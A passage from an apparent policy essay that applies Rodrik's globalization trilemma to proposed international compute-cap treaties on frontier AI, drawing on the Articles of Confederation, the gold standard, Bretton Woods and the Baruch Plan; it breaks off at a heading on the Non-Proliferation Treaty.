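# International AI Governance, National Sovereignty and Democratic Control: Can All Three Be Had?

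## The three goals and why they may conflict

International AI governance is the effort to bring artificial intelligence under rules that hold in more than one country. Some people working on it want to go beyond declarations and voluntary standards to a binding treaty that would cap the computation anyone may use to train a new model. Such a treaty would have to last for years, perhaps decades, so it would bind governments elected after their country signed. The economist Dani Rodrik described this kind of difficulty in a 2000 paper about trade and finance. He argued that a society can fully have at most two of three things: deep international integration, the nation-state and mass democratic politics. Economists call such a claim a trilemma. Few authors have applied Rodrik's trilemma directly to AI, and it is not obvious that it carries over.

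Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. If voters in a member country came to believe that the cap was in the wrong place, their government could not change it alone. The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, could change it immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but only for thirty days. A longer change would need the approval of an Executive Council, which starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Every other party could send the council recommendations, which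 it would be free to ignore. American voters would therefore have more influence than Brazilian ones, but an American president elected on a promise to raise the cap would still need Beijing's agreement.

Voters would keep the legal right to reject the cap altogether, since their government could withdraw on twelve months' notice. During those months it would have to send its large clusters of AI chips abroad or disable them permanently. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or even air strikes if other parties had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. It is therefore less clear how much the right to withdraw would be worth in practice.

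### What the words mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" models are those that can do many kinds of task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term in nearly this sense in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several: some compare a model with the best existing ones, some add a test for dangerous capabilities, and some only set a threshold of computation. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, define the frontier by capability and decline to fix any number, because the boundary moves as the technology does. This is sensible in a report but would be awkward in a treaty, because inspectors need a written limit to enforce.

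Treaty drafters therefore propose to cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty, about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4. The proposed cap is less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so compute serves as a proxy.

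A compute threshold is a proxy for a model's ability, and it becomes outdated. The usual method adds up the operations in pre-training, when a model first learns from huge amounts of data, and in post-training, when developers refine it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes work that this sum often misses, such as generating artificial training data or distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger one. Better algorithms also get more ability out of the same number of operations each year. A threshold that is right when an agreement is signed will probably be wrong a few years later, so whoever may revise it holds much of the real power. This is why it matters so much that two governments control revision in the MIRI draft.

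A binding regime is a set of international rules that states are legally required to follow, with some means of checking compliance and enforcing the rules. Verification means checking compliance, through inspectors or technical means such as monitoring chips.

People often confuse two senses of sovereignty. Formal sovereignty is a state's legal right to make and change its own rules. Effective sovereignty is its actual ability to shape what happens within its borders. Draghi (2019) distinguished the two in *Sovereignty in a globalised world*, a speech he gave in Bologna as president of the European Central Bank. He said that a country closed to the world economy is independent, but if it relies on foreign food aid to feed its people, it is hardly sovereign in any meaningful sense. Draghi was defending the European Union to a public whose trust in it had fallen from 57% to 42% in twelve years,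 but the distinction holds up without his conclusion. Applied to AI, it suggests that a country outside a treaty keeps its legal freedom but may still have no say over a dangerous model that a company trains on another continent.

States can also pool sovereignty, which means deciding jointly and accepting that any one of them can be outvoted. The MIRI draft does not really do this, because neither member of its two-member council can be outvoted and other states have no vote. A different draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes much closer. Under its Article III, a council of fifteen would decide changes to the cap by majority if it could not reach consensus within a day. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to states that the other parties elect, so even the United States or China could be outvoted.

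Democratic control means voters' ability to choose, change and remove the people and the rules that govern them. It covers both process (elections, parliaments and the peaceful removal of governments) and content (which policies are really open to choice). A country can keep the process intact and still lose much of the content if every party that might win has to govern in the same way. This usually happens through insulated bodies, such as independent central banks, which voters and ministers cannot direct from day to day. There are often good reasons for insulating them, and some of those reasons would also apply to a treaty's technical staff.

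### Why anyone wants international rules

The case for a binding regime rests on two observations. First, Qiao and colleagues describe the risks of frontier AI as cutting across borders, as a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen that AI helped to make would. Second, competition can lead to what Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom, in which actors cut back safety precautions step by step to gain an advantage. A developer that slows down alone loses ground and may not make the world any safer, because a less careful rival takes its place. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence partly because he believed it would happen without him.

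Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about everyone else, they think the next contender would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses by people who favour a treaty, and the gaps between countries shift. But whatever the exact figures, a national pause would be insufficient if others could catch up before researchers solved the safety problem.

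Some people accept the problem but not the remedy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that figures as different as Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have called for some kind of global oversight. It argues that international institutions are weakening, that any such scheme must take account of every country's sovereignty, and that the United States would do better to build working arrangements at home first.

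### The trilemma Rodrik borrowed

Rodrik (2000), in *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?*, built his argument by analogy with a standard result in monetary economics. A government can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital across its borders, and an independent monetary policy (setting interest rates to suit conditions at home), but not all three. The result comes from models of the 1960s. Ito and Kawai (2024) trace it to Robert Mundell's 1963 work, and Aizenman (2018) to the framework named after Mundell and Marcus Fleming.

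The proof is short, and *A Tale of Two Trilemmas* gives it in a couple of lines. If investors can move money freely, they will move it until they expect the same return everywhere. Write *i* for the interest rate at home, *i\** for the rate abroad and *d* for the yearly fall that investors expect in the home currency. Then

*i* = *i\** + *d*

If the exchange rate is fixed and investors believe it will stay fixed, *d* is zero and *i* has to equal *i\**, so home interest rates must match foreign rates. If the central bank holds its rate at 2% while the rest of the world pays 5%, investors sell the currency and take their money abroad. The bank then has only three lasting options. It can raise its rate to 5% and give up its independent policy, let the currency fall and give up the peg, or forbid the money to leave and give up open capital markets.

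Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor (2004), in *Monetary Sovereignty, Exchange Rates, and Capital Controls*, tested the monetary trilemma on data from the years between the two world wars and found strong support for it. By their account, governments before 1914 had combined fixed exchange rates with free movement of capital. As their countries became more democratic, voters pressed them to manage the economy at home, and they had to give up one of the two older commitments. On this reading, democracy is the reason governments began to want the trilemma's third goal.

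### From money to politics

Rodrik's own argument starts from a puzzle about trade. By 2000 governments had been cutting tariffs and other formal barriers for three decades, yet the world economy was still far from a single market. Two years later, *Feasible Globalizations* (Rodrik, 2002) restated the argument and cited a study that found twenty times as much trade between two Canadian provinces as between a province and an American state the same distance away. Later studies put the figure much lower, but they also found that borders reduce trade.

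His explanation is that law stops at the border. If a foreign customer breaks a contract, the customer's courts may not want to enforce it, and international courts mostly cannot. Many transactions are not fully covered by a contract. If a bottle of soda explodes in a buyer's hand, the country's product liability law protects the buyer, but no real equivalent exists between countries. Differences in regulation also add costs. The European Union banned beef from hormone-treated cattle, and the United States set standards for gasoline under its Clean Air Act. Both measures were ordinary acts of domestic politics, but they led to disputes at the World Trade Organization because they kept foreign goods out.

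The whole argument depends on the idea that a country's democratically chosen rules are also barriers to trade for outsiders. Markets can merge completely only if differences between national rules no longer impede trade, which raises the question of who removes those differences.

Rodrik defined nation-states as territorial entities "with independent powers of making and administering the law", which is close to formal sovereignty. He defined mass politics as a system in which the franchise is unrestricted, political mobilisation is high, and institutions respond to the groups that mobilise. The last condition matters most. A country where everyone may vote but nothing changes as a result fails it, so his definition covers the content of politics as well as the process. The definition does not require the politics to be national.

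Three pairs are then possible.

A country that keeps both the nation-state and full integration needs laws that markets everywhere find convenient, which it gets by adopting international standards or by competing with other countries to look attractive. Rodrik calls this the Golden Straitjacket, a term from the journalist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that the economy grows while politics shrinks until voters are choosing between Pepsi and Coke. Parliaments still sit, but economic decisions move to insulated bodies, social insurance shrinks or is privatized, and keeping investors' confidence replaces longer-term development as a goal. The country gives up mass politics, mostly its content. Rodrik thought the end of the gold standard showed how hard it is to combine the nation-state and full integration with a full electorate.

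The world could instead keep integration and mass politics and give up the nation-state, which he called global federalism. His model was the United States, where states differ in their taxes and regulations but a national constitution, government and judiciary hold a single market together. Politics would move to the global level without shrinking. National governments might survive with much smaller powers under a world legislature and world courts. Each country's citizens would lose the ability to decide as a separate people but gain a vote on the global rules that bind them.

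The remaining option keeps the nation-state and mass politics and gives up deep integration. Rodrik called it the Bretton Woods compromise, after the 1944 conference that set up the post-war monetary order. Countries agreed to remove some barriers at the border and not to discriminate among their trading partners, and otherwise ran their economies as they liked. Most kept controls on capital, and farming and textiles stayed largely outside the trade rules. In his account, governments had mostly abandoned the compromise by the 1980s, and the world had since been somewhere between the three options.

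The political trilemma is weaker than the monetary one, and Rodrik did not hide that. The monetary trilemma follows from an equation about investors' returns. The political one rests on a figure drawn "by analogy" and a thought experiment about a perfectly integrated world, in a paper where Rodrik announced that he was about to speculate wildly. An obvious reply is that voters might choose the common rules, in which case nobody has lost anything. That seems right as long as they keep choosing them. The conflict appears when they change their minds, because full integration requires that the change have no effect. A large majority might support a cap on AI training in the year it is signed, for example, and the conflict could arise at a later election if voters turned against it.

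Rodrik thought global federalism was the most likely outcome over the next hundred years or so, and he admitted that it was also the one he liked best. He expected technology to keep integrating markets and to make distance matter less to government. He also expected that people would not want to give up either the wealth that integration brings or their rights to representation. The part of this forecast he called most dicey was that losers from integration, such as labour groups and environmentalists, would form an alliance with winners, such as exporters and banks, as they all came to prefer rules made at the global level.

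For the next twenty years, he expected that either repeated financial crises would leave electorates shaken enough to accept the straitjacket, or governments would turn to protection in a backlash against integration. He thought both were more likely than federalism in the short run. By 2002 he was calling global federalism "at best a century away" and arguing for a new version of the Bretton Woods compromise.

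### Four questions

The corners of Rodrik's triangle are pure types, and real regimes fall between them. How much of each goal a regime gives up depends mostly on who makes its rules, who can revise them, who enforces them, and how a party leaves. These four questions apply to every episode and proposal from the American union onwards.

Who makes a rule is mainly a question of process, including whether elected governments negotiated it, whether parliaments approved it, and whether a country can be bound by a rule it voted against. Over time, control over a rule's content depends on who can revise it. Conditions change, as compute thresholds show, and if only two capitals or a panel of experts can adjust a rule, everyone else has no say in how it changes. Draghi made a related point about Europe, that fixed rules cannot be updated quickly when something unforeseen happens, while institutions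 with some discretion can respond. Discretion keeps rules up to date, but it also moves decisions further from voters.

A government keeps effective sovereignty, whatever the treaty text, when it enforces the rules on itself, but gives some up when foreign inspectors can stop a training run. How much formal sovereignty matters in practice depends on the terms for leaving. Nearly every treaty lets a state withdraw, but some require only a few months' notice, while others, like the MIRI draft, would require the departing state to hand over its chips first.

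## The American union, the gold standard and Bretton Woods, 1781 to 1973

Rodrik gave a historical example for each pair of goals: the United States for global federalism, the gold standard for the Golden Straitjacket, and Bretton Woods for the compromise named after it. He wrote only a few sentences about each in 2000. Each arrangement bound governments to common rules for years, and at some point people tried to change the rules or leave, so there is a record of what happened.

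### The American union

Thirteen British colonies declared independence in 1776, and by 1781 all of them had ratified a common charter, the *Articles of Confederation*. Under Article II, each state kept its "sovereignty, freedom and independence" and every power that it did not expressly give to Congress. Each state had one vote in Congress. According to *Confederation and Taxation*, part of a Macmillan history textbook, routine business needed the votes of seven states and declaring war needed nine. Article XIII, as reprinted by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, required every state to abide by Congress's decisions and made the union perpetual. Any change to the charter needed the agreement of all thirteen legislatures.

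This regime was binding on paper, but Congress had no means of enforcing it. Congress could not tax, only send each state a bill, called a requisition, which the state's legislature could decide whether to pay. In February 1786 a committee of Congress reported that the states had paid $2,457,987 in just over four years (the University of Chicago Press reprints the report under *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 1*). Over the last fourteen months they had paid at a rate of $371,052 a year, which the committee thought too little to run even the cheapest government in peacetime. Payments on the French and Dutch war loans were about to average nearly $1 million a year. Later in 1786 the Treasury warned the states in a circular, published by the online archive Documenting the American South, that without a better way of raising money the confederacy "must inevitably be dissolved".

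The states' poverty was only part of the problem. Suppose a dollar in the federal treasury bought two dollars' worth of defence, spread evenly over thirteen states. The state that paid the dollar would get back about fifteen cents of benefit, and it would share in the defence the others paid for whether it contributed or not. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *United States then, Europe now*, Sargent (2011) draws the general lesson that a central government cannot rely on voluntary payments from its members.

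In 1785 Congress asked the states for $3 million, four times the previous year's levy. According to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*, two legislatures ignored the request and town meetings in New Hampshire refused it. Armed protest followed, most famously in Massachusetts, where indebted farmers led by Daniel Shays shut down the courts. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty, 1999) concludes that the states could have afforded a national army to put down the rebellion, but that each had an incentive to withhold its share. Massachusetts eventually used a force that Boston merchants paid for.

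In February 1781 Congress sought a tax of its own by asking the states for the power to levy a 5% duty on imports. Members had first struck out a clause that would have let Congress appoint the collectors, according to the Center's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). Even this weaker version failed when Rhode Island, which had less than 2% of the country's people at the first census, refused it. Congress tried again in 1783 with a temporary duty, and New York refused. By Sargent's account, the other twelve states approved each time.

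*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?*, an essay published by the free-market Mercatus Center, treats Congress's trouble in raising money as a benefit. This view has some merit, since a legislature that can refuse a tax gives its voters real control over it. The import duty is a difficult case for it, though, because one small state's refusal also overrode the voters of the other twelve.

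Each of the thirteen states set its own tariffs. When one retaliated against British trade discrimination, its neighbours undercut it, so Britain could play the states off against each other. The same problem makes a country reluctant to slow AI development alone.

The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 to revise the Articles wrote a new constitution instead. Alexander Hamilton explained the main change in No. 15 of *The Federalist Papers*, the essays that he, James Madison and John Jay wrote to win support for it. The "great and radical vice" of the old system, he wrote, was that Congress made laws for state governments and not for individuals. Under the Constitution, Congress could tax people directly and controlled tariffs. A federal customs officer collected the duty from the importer, and a federal court heard the case if the importer refused to pay, so a state legislature that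 disliked the duty no longer had any payment to withhold. An AI treaty that binds governments, and leaves each of them to restrain its own companies, is closer to the old system.

The delegates also broke Article XIII by asking for ratification by specially elected conventions in nine states instead of by all thirteen legislatures. Madison defended this in No. 43 of the same essays by arguing that a pact resting on ordinary acts of legislatures is only a treaty, and that when one party breaks a treaty, the others are no longer bound by it. Later amendments would need two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so Rhode Island alone could no longer block one.

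Rhode Island's voters rejected the Constitution by more than ten to one in a March 1788 referendum that the Constitution's supporters boycotted. In May 1790, with the state still outside the union, the US Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade. Later that month a state convention, formally free to refuse, ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32.

At first, states generally limited the vote to white men with property or a record of paying tax, though several let free Black men vote. State legislatures chose the senators until 1913. Women won the vote nationally in 1920, and most Black southerners could not vote in practice until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. By Rodrik's definition, which requires an unrestricted franchise, the United States has had mass politics for only about a quarter of its history. The common market came almost two centuries earlier, through a bargain among a small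 electorate. The American case therefore shows that a federation can become a mass democracy, but it is much weaker evidence that mass democracies would agree to federate.

The union also took some choices away from voters, and in this respect it was somewhat like the Golden Straitjacket. The Constitution barred the states from issuing paper money, which several had done in the 1780s to help debtors. In 1790 Congress took over the states' war debts and honoured old federal bonds that had been trading at deep discounts. Sargent observes that those low prices had reflected an expectation of low taxes, so the founders kept their promises to creditors by breaking promises to taxpayers. He sees some truth in the historian Charles Beard's controversial claim that the framers were protecting creditors' interests.

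The Constitution does not say whether a state may leave the union. The first serious confrontation over leaving concerned tariffs, a power the states had handed over. South Carolina's planters sold cotton abroad and bought manufactured goods, so a tariff protecting northern factories raised their costs and protected nothing they made. In November 1832 a state convention declared the federal tariff void in South Carolina, an act known as nullification, and threatened to secede if the federal government used force. Congress authorised President Andrew Jackson to use the army, but it also cut the tariff in stages. South Carolina backed down, but the dispute did not settle whether a state could leave.

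In November 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without any electoral votes from the states that would secede. South Carolina called another convention, which repealed the state's ratification of 1788, and ten more states followed. Madison had wanted ratifying conventions because they would give the union a firmer basis than legislatures could, but they also gave secessionists a way to claim that the people of a state had withdrawn their consent. The war that followed killed around 700,000 soldiers. In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could leave only by revolution or with the consent of the others.

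The southern states left to protect slavery, and nearly four in ten of their inhabitants were enslaved, so the conflict should not be read as a contest between union and self-government. It does show that a federation can last seventy years without a rule on leaving, and that the lack of one can be catastrophic when a large minority faces being outvoted on something it will not give up. The states permanently lost most of their independence. The union has outlasted both of the monetary systems that Rodrik compared it with.

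### How the gold standard worked

The gold standard was created by national laws, not a treaty. Each government passed its own law fixing the value of its currency in gold, and could repeal it at any time. Most large economies had passed such laws by the end of the 1870s. A pound was worth 4.86 times as much gold as a dollar, so it exchanged for about $4.86, and that fixed rate was called its parity. According to *Globalization's Wrong Turn* (Rodrik 2019), governments also had to keep their borders open to finance and repay their foreign debts under all circumstances.

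On the four questions, the gold standard looks like complete national control. Parliaments made the rule and could revise it, no foreign official enforced it, and a country could leave by a single act. In practice, investors enforced the rule by moving their money out of any country whose commitment they doubted.

If Britain imported more than it exported, people who received pounds swapped them for gold at the Bank of England and shipped the gold abroad. The law obliged the Bank to redeem its notes in gold, so as its reserve shrank, it had to raise its interest rate to stop the drain. The higher rate drew in foreign money within days. Over the following months it also made borrowing more expensive, so firms invested less and laid people off. Weak demand pushed down wages and prices until British goods were cheap enough to sell abroad again, and gold flowed back.

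A little algebra shows why wages carried the burden. Write *P* for British prices, *P\** for American prices and *e* for the number of dollars a pound buys. The price of British goods relative to American ones is then

*c* = *eP* / *P\**

If *c* is 10% too high, a country with a floating currency can adjust quickly by letting *e* fall by about 10%. Under the gold standard *e* could not move, and the British government did not control *P\**, so *P* had to fall. Most of *P* was wages. If everyone had accepted a 10% pay cut at once, little else would have needed to change. But workers who took a cut still owed the same rent and debts, and nobody wanted to go first, so employers cut jobs until people were desperate enough to accept less.

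People who could not vote or strike had few ways to resist this. Rodrik argues that once everyone could vote and labour had organised, governments could no longer impose it. The earliest warning he cites is the American populist movement of the 1890s, in which farmers facing heavy debts and falling crop prices demanded that the government coin silver as well as gold. William Jennings Bryan won the Democratic nomination on that programme in 1896 but lost the election. New discoveries of gold then eased credit, and the movement faded.

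The years before 1914 fit this argument only loosely. France and Germany both gave all adult men the vote in national elections from the early 1870s and stayed on gold until the First World War without a serious revolt, so the vote alone was evidently not enough to force a country off gold. Rodrik's definition of mass politics also requires responsive institutions. That may explain Germany, where governments did not answer to parliament, but it does not explain France. Gently rising prices after the mid-1890s probably mattered too, because adjustment then seldom required large pay cuts.

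### Leaving gold, 1925 to 1936

Britain had effectively suspended the gold standard during the First World War. In 1925 Winston Churchill, as chancellor, restored it at the old rate of $4.86, although British prices had risen more than American ones. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought this overvalued the pound by about 10%. By then almost all men and most women over thirty could vote, and trade unions were far stronger than before the war. Coal owners, who depended on exports, demanded that miners accept lower pay and longer hours. The miners refused, and other unions joined them in the general strike of May 1926. The strike failed after nine days, but wages across the economy hardly fell, and unemployment stayed at about a tenth of insured workers for the rest of the decade.

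Britain left the gold standard in 1931 less deliberately than in Rodrik's account, in which business and labour demanded lower interest rates and the government chose the domestic economy over the rules. In August the Labour cabinet split over cutting unemployment benefit to reassure foreign lenders. A coalition took office to save the pound and cut public pay, and sailors of the Atlantic Fleet at Invergordon refused to put to sea. Withdrawals of money sped up, and on 21 September the government suspended gold payments, which voters had not asked it to do, because it was running out of reserves.

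Rodrik's conflict was still real in 1931, but it worked through what investors expected voters to do. Investors sold pounds partly because they doubted that any British government could impose still more unemployment. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen has made this loss of credibility central to his explanation of the period. Before the war, investors expected a central bank to defend its parity, so they sent money in when the currency weakened. Once workers could punish a government at the polls, investors had reason to take their money out.

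The American exit is closer to his version. Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, during a banking panic, and took the dollar off gold the following month. In January 1934 he raised the price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35. But Roosevelt's party had campaigned on preserving a sound currency.

France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Italy and Poland tried to stay on gold as the "gold bloc". Belgium gave up in March 1935. That summer the French government cut public salaries by decree, without the normal vote in parliament. The left-wing Popular Front won the 1936 election after promising neither deflation nor devaluation, then devalued in September. The Swiss and Dutch left gold within days. French politics had also helped keep the country on gold until then. The franc had lost about four-fifths of its value between 1914 and 1926, savers remembered it, and many voters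 wanted a hard currency even if it meant a long slump.

Countries that left the gold standard early recovered early. Wolf (2010), in *Europe's Great Depression*, reports that manufacturing output in the United States and most of Europe bottomed out around the middle of 1932, and that recovery generally began about half a year after a country abandoned gold. By 1935 British industrial output was a little above its 1929 level, while French output was still about a quarter below. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of leaving gold, because governments did not choose their exit dates at random and a country that devalues takes some customers from those that have not. But leaving also allowed a central bank to cut interest rates, which helps at home without necessarily hurting anyone abroad. It is also hard to explain the recoveries as one general rebound, since they followed exits at different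 dates in different countries.

The interwar gold standard did more harm in countries that owed money abroad. Piattoni and Notermans find the tension between gold and democracy sharpest in Europe's indebted periphery, and an essay on VoxEU describes how international commitments became a focus of political disorder once they required falling prices at home. In Germany, the extreme case, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut wages and spending from 1930 through presidential emergency decrees, which did not need a parliamentary majority. In July 1931 Germany restricted the flow of money out of the country but kept the mark's official gold value. Unemployment passed six million early in 1932, and Hitler became chancellor a year later, leaving Germany with only one of Rodrik's three goals, the nation-state.

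Foreign governments could also use a financial crisis for their own ends. After Austria's largest bank collapsed in May 1931, France wanted Austria to give up a planned customs union with Germany in return for a loan. Michael Bordo, an economic historian at Rutgers University, sets Rodrik's trilemma beside three others. One of them, which fits this case well, holds that open capital markets, national sovereignty and international order cannot all coexist.

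Nikolaus Wolf's *Crises and Policy Responses within the Political Trilemma* (2012) later applied Rodrik's framework to Europe, comparing 1929–1936 with 2008–2011. Wolf argued that the debate about the euro had missed how political such crises are. Economists were asking whether debts were payable and exchange rates sensible, while Wolf used the framework to examine voters and governments. He also related it to the monetary trilemma and discussed its limits.

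The comparison is useful because the terms for leaving differed so much. A government in 1931 could suspend gold payments over a weekend and go on using its own banknotes. A euro member in 2011 had no currency of its own, so leaving would have meant creating one in the middle of a bank run. Countries outside such arrangements had more freedom to respond. O'Rourke (2011) counts floating exchange rates as one reason why governments handled the crisis of 2008–9 so much better than that of 1929–32. Because Wolf compares only two crises, which differed in many other ways, the comparison is better for explaining what governments did than for testing Rodrik's claim.

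### Bretton Woods

Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 to design a system that would keep exchange rates stable without forcing countries to cut wages again. They created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to run it. The United States would sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce, and other members would peg their currencies to the dollar or to gold. A country could change its peg to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the agreement did not define. It needed the Fund's approval only once its changes added up to more than 10%. In the equation above, *e* could move again, but only in occasional steps.

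The agreement also let governments restrict capital flows across their borders. Keynes, who led the British delegation, regarded these controls as a "permanent arrangement". In terms of the monetary trilemma, governments gave up open capital markets to keep both their pegs and control of their own interest rates.

Trade rules came separately, in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, and mainly reduced tariffs and quotas on manufactured goods. Developing countries could do largely as they liked, and rich ones could make exceptions when voters objected strongly enough. For example, when a surge of imported clothing threatened jobs in rich countries in the early 1970s, governments negotiated a special regime that allowed quotas again. Rodrik argued in 2002 that the whole system succeeded because its architects put national economic management and democratic politics ahead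 of integration.

As evidence, he notes that rich and poor economies grew at unprecedented rates and that exports rose from under 5% of world output in 1945 to 16% in 1981. These dates exaggerate the system's success, because the war had wrecked ordinary trade by 1945 and the fixed exchange rates had been gone for eight years by 1981. Much of the growth also came from rebuilding, and from other countries adopting techniques that American firms already used. The record does support the narrower claim that trade can grow very fast while governments keep wide control over their own economies.

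The answers to the four questions show that Bretton Woods required little of most members and gave the United States a great deal of power. American and British officials wrote most of the text, while much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. Amending the Fund's articles took three-fifths of the members with four-fifths of the votes, and the United States began with about a third of the votes, so it could block any amendment alone. The Fund's main sanction was to refuse loans, as it did to France for several years after France devalued over its objections in 1948. A member could leave by sending a letter, and its withdrawal took effect on the day the Fund received it. A country could also break the central rule and remain a member, as Canada did when it let its dollar float from 1950 to 1962.

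The system started slowly and ended quickly. Most western European governments did not let foreigners convert their currencies freely until the end of 1958. Once they did, capital controls became harder to police. Harold James (2022), a historian of the international economy, describes how traders moved money across borders by changing the timing of their payments. An importer who expected the pound to fall would pay foreign bills early, and an exporter would leave foreign earnings abroad for a few extra weeks. Inspectors could not easily tell these payments from ordinary business, but together they could drain a country's reserves. Britain devalued the pound in 1967 after years of such payments.

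The dollar had a different weakness. Other countries needed dollars for their reserves, and they could build up those reserves only if more dollars flowed out of the United States than came back. The more dollars they held, the less plausible it became that Washington could redeem them all in gold. By the mid-1960s foreign governments held more dollars than the American gold stock could cover. The United States could have defended the gold price with higher interest rates and more unemployment, as the gold standard would have required. President Richard Nixon, who faced an election in 1972, refused. On 15 August 1971, without consulting the IMF, he stopped selling gold to foreign governments. Governments agreed on new pegs that December, but these lasted little more than a year, and by March 1973 the main currencies were floating.

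In Rodrik's scheme, this pair of goals should have been the easiest to maintain, since it required the least of voters. Yet the exchange-rate system lasted under three decades and worked as designed for less than half that time. The monetary trilemma explains its collapse better than the political one does. Capital had begun to move despite the controls, and governments would not give up control of interest rates, so they abandoned the pegs. The system could absorb Britain's devaluation in 1967, but it could not survive the United States refusing to follow the rules.

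The world economy became more integrated under floating rates, though many people had expected it to split, as it had between the wars. With no peg to defend, a government could open its capital markets and still set its own interest rates. The United States abolished its capital controls in 1974, and Britain did so in 1979. The trade half of the compromise lasted longer. Rodrik dates its decline to the 1980s, when trade agreements began to cover antitrust policy and health and safety standards, which governments had previously left to domestic politics.

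## International control of nuclear and chemical weapons, 1946 to 2026

Governments accepted common rules under the gold standard and Bretton Woods in order to trade and invest. They sign weapons treaties to prevent a disaster that a single country could cause, and they need inspectors because they do not trust one another. Proposed limits on frontier AI have the same aim and would need inspectors for the same reason, so the nuclear and chemical treaties are their closest precedents.

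### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission how the United States might give them up. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed a new International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity worldwide that could lead to a bomb, and license all other nuclear activities.

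Baruch wanted international ownership because inspection alone seemed too weak. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for bombs, so inspectors who visit a government's plant have to judge what the government intends. Under the plan they would not need to, because merely possessing an enrichment plant would put a government in clear violation (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The idea came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had done most to shape, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager consider a similar monopoly for AI in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). They too expect it to need less invasive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty.

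Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless activities was "not hard and fast", and he wanted regular reviews so that it could move as science advanced. Since the Authority would have had a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, only its staff would have known enough to say where the line should go. This very powerful body would have recruited its staff for competence, and voters could not have removed them.

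Baruch estimated that a country which seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months. He therefore wanted punishment to be quick, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had not gone nearly so far. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", although the American press mostly liked the plan. Baruch did not explain in his speech how a country might leave. In practice, a government that wanted to leave would have had to take over the Authority's plants on its own soil, which Baruch had listed as a crime.

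Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a much simpler treaty. Governments would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, to destroy any they had within three months, and to pass laws within six months to punish violators. International control could be worked out afterwards. Each government would have policed itself, so the Soviet Union could not have checked whether the Americans had kept a few bombs, and the Americans could not have checked whether the Soviet Union was building any.

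Gromyko formally rejected the American plan on 24 July. At the end of the year, ten of the commission's twelve members endorsed the plan's main points, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its own bomb fourteen months later.

The Soviet Union had two separate objections to the Baruch Plan, the first of which concerned the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working, and it would release its technical knowledge in stages. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveys of its uranium, which it regarded as a military secret. President Truman had told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. This objection arose from distrust, and a better timetable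 could in principle have resolved it.

The other objection did not depend on the timetable. The Authority would have run plants and mines inside the Soviet Union and made decisions by majority vote. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the majority clearly belonged to the United States. A country can accept pooled sovereignty more easily if it expects to win some of the votes, and the commission's vote suggested that Moscow would lose nearly all of them.

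In 1947 the Soviet Union offered regular international inspections of nuclear plants that governments would still own, and in 1948 it agreed that a ban on nuclear weapons and international control could start at the same time. This removed much of the disagreement over sequence, but the talks still failed because the Soviet Union would not accept international ownership or give up its veto, and the United States would not accept inspection alone.

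The plan might have failed even if it had asked states to give up less sovereignty. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, he and his foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Since Stalin wanted a bomb, he would probably have refused a less demanding plan too. The US Senate might not have ratified the plan either. Baruch made his offer "subject of course to our constitutional processes", which were never tested.

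### Safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

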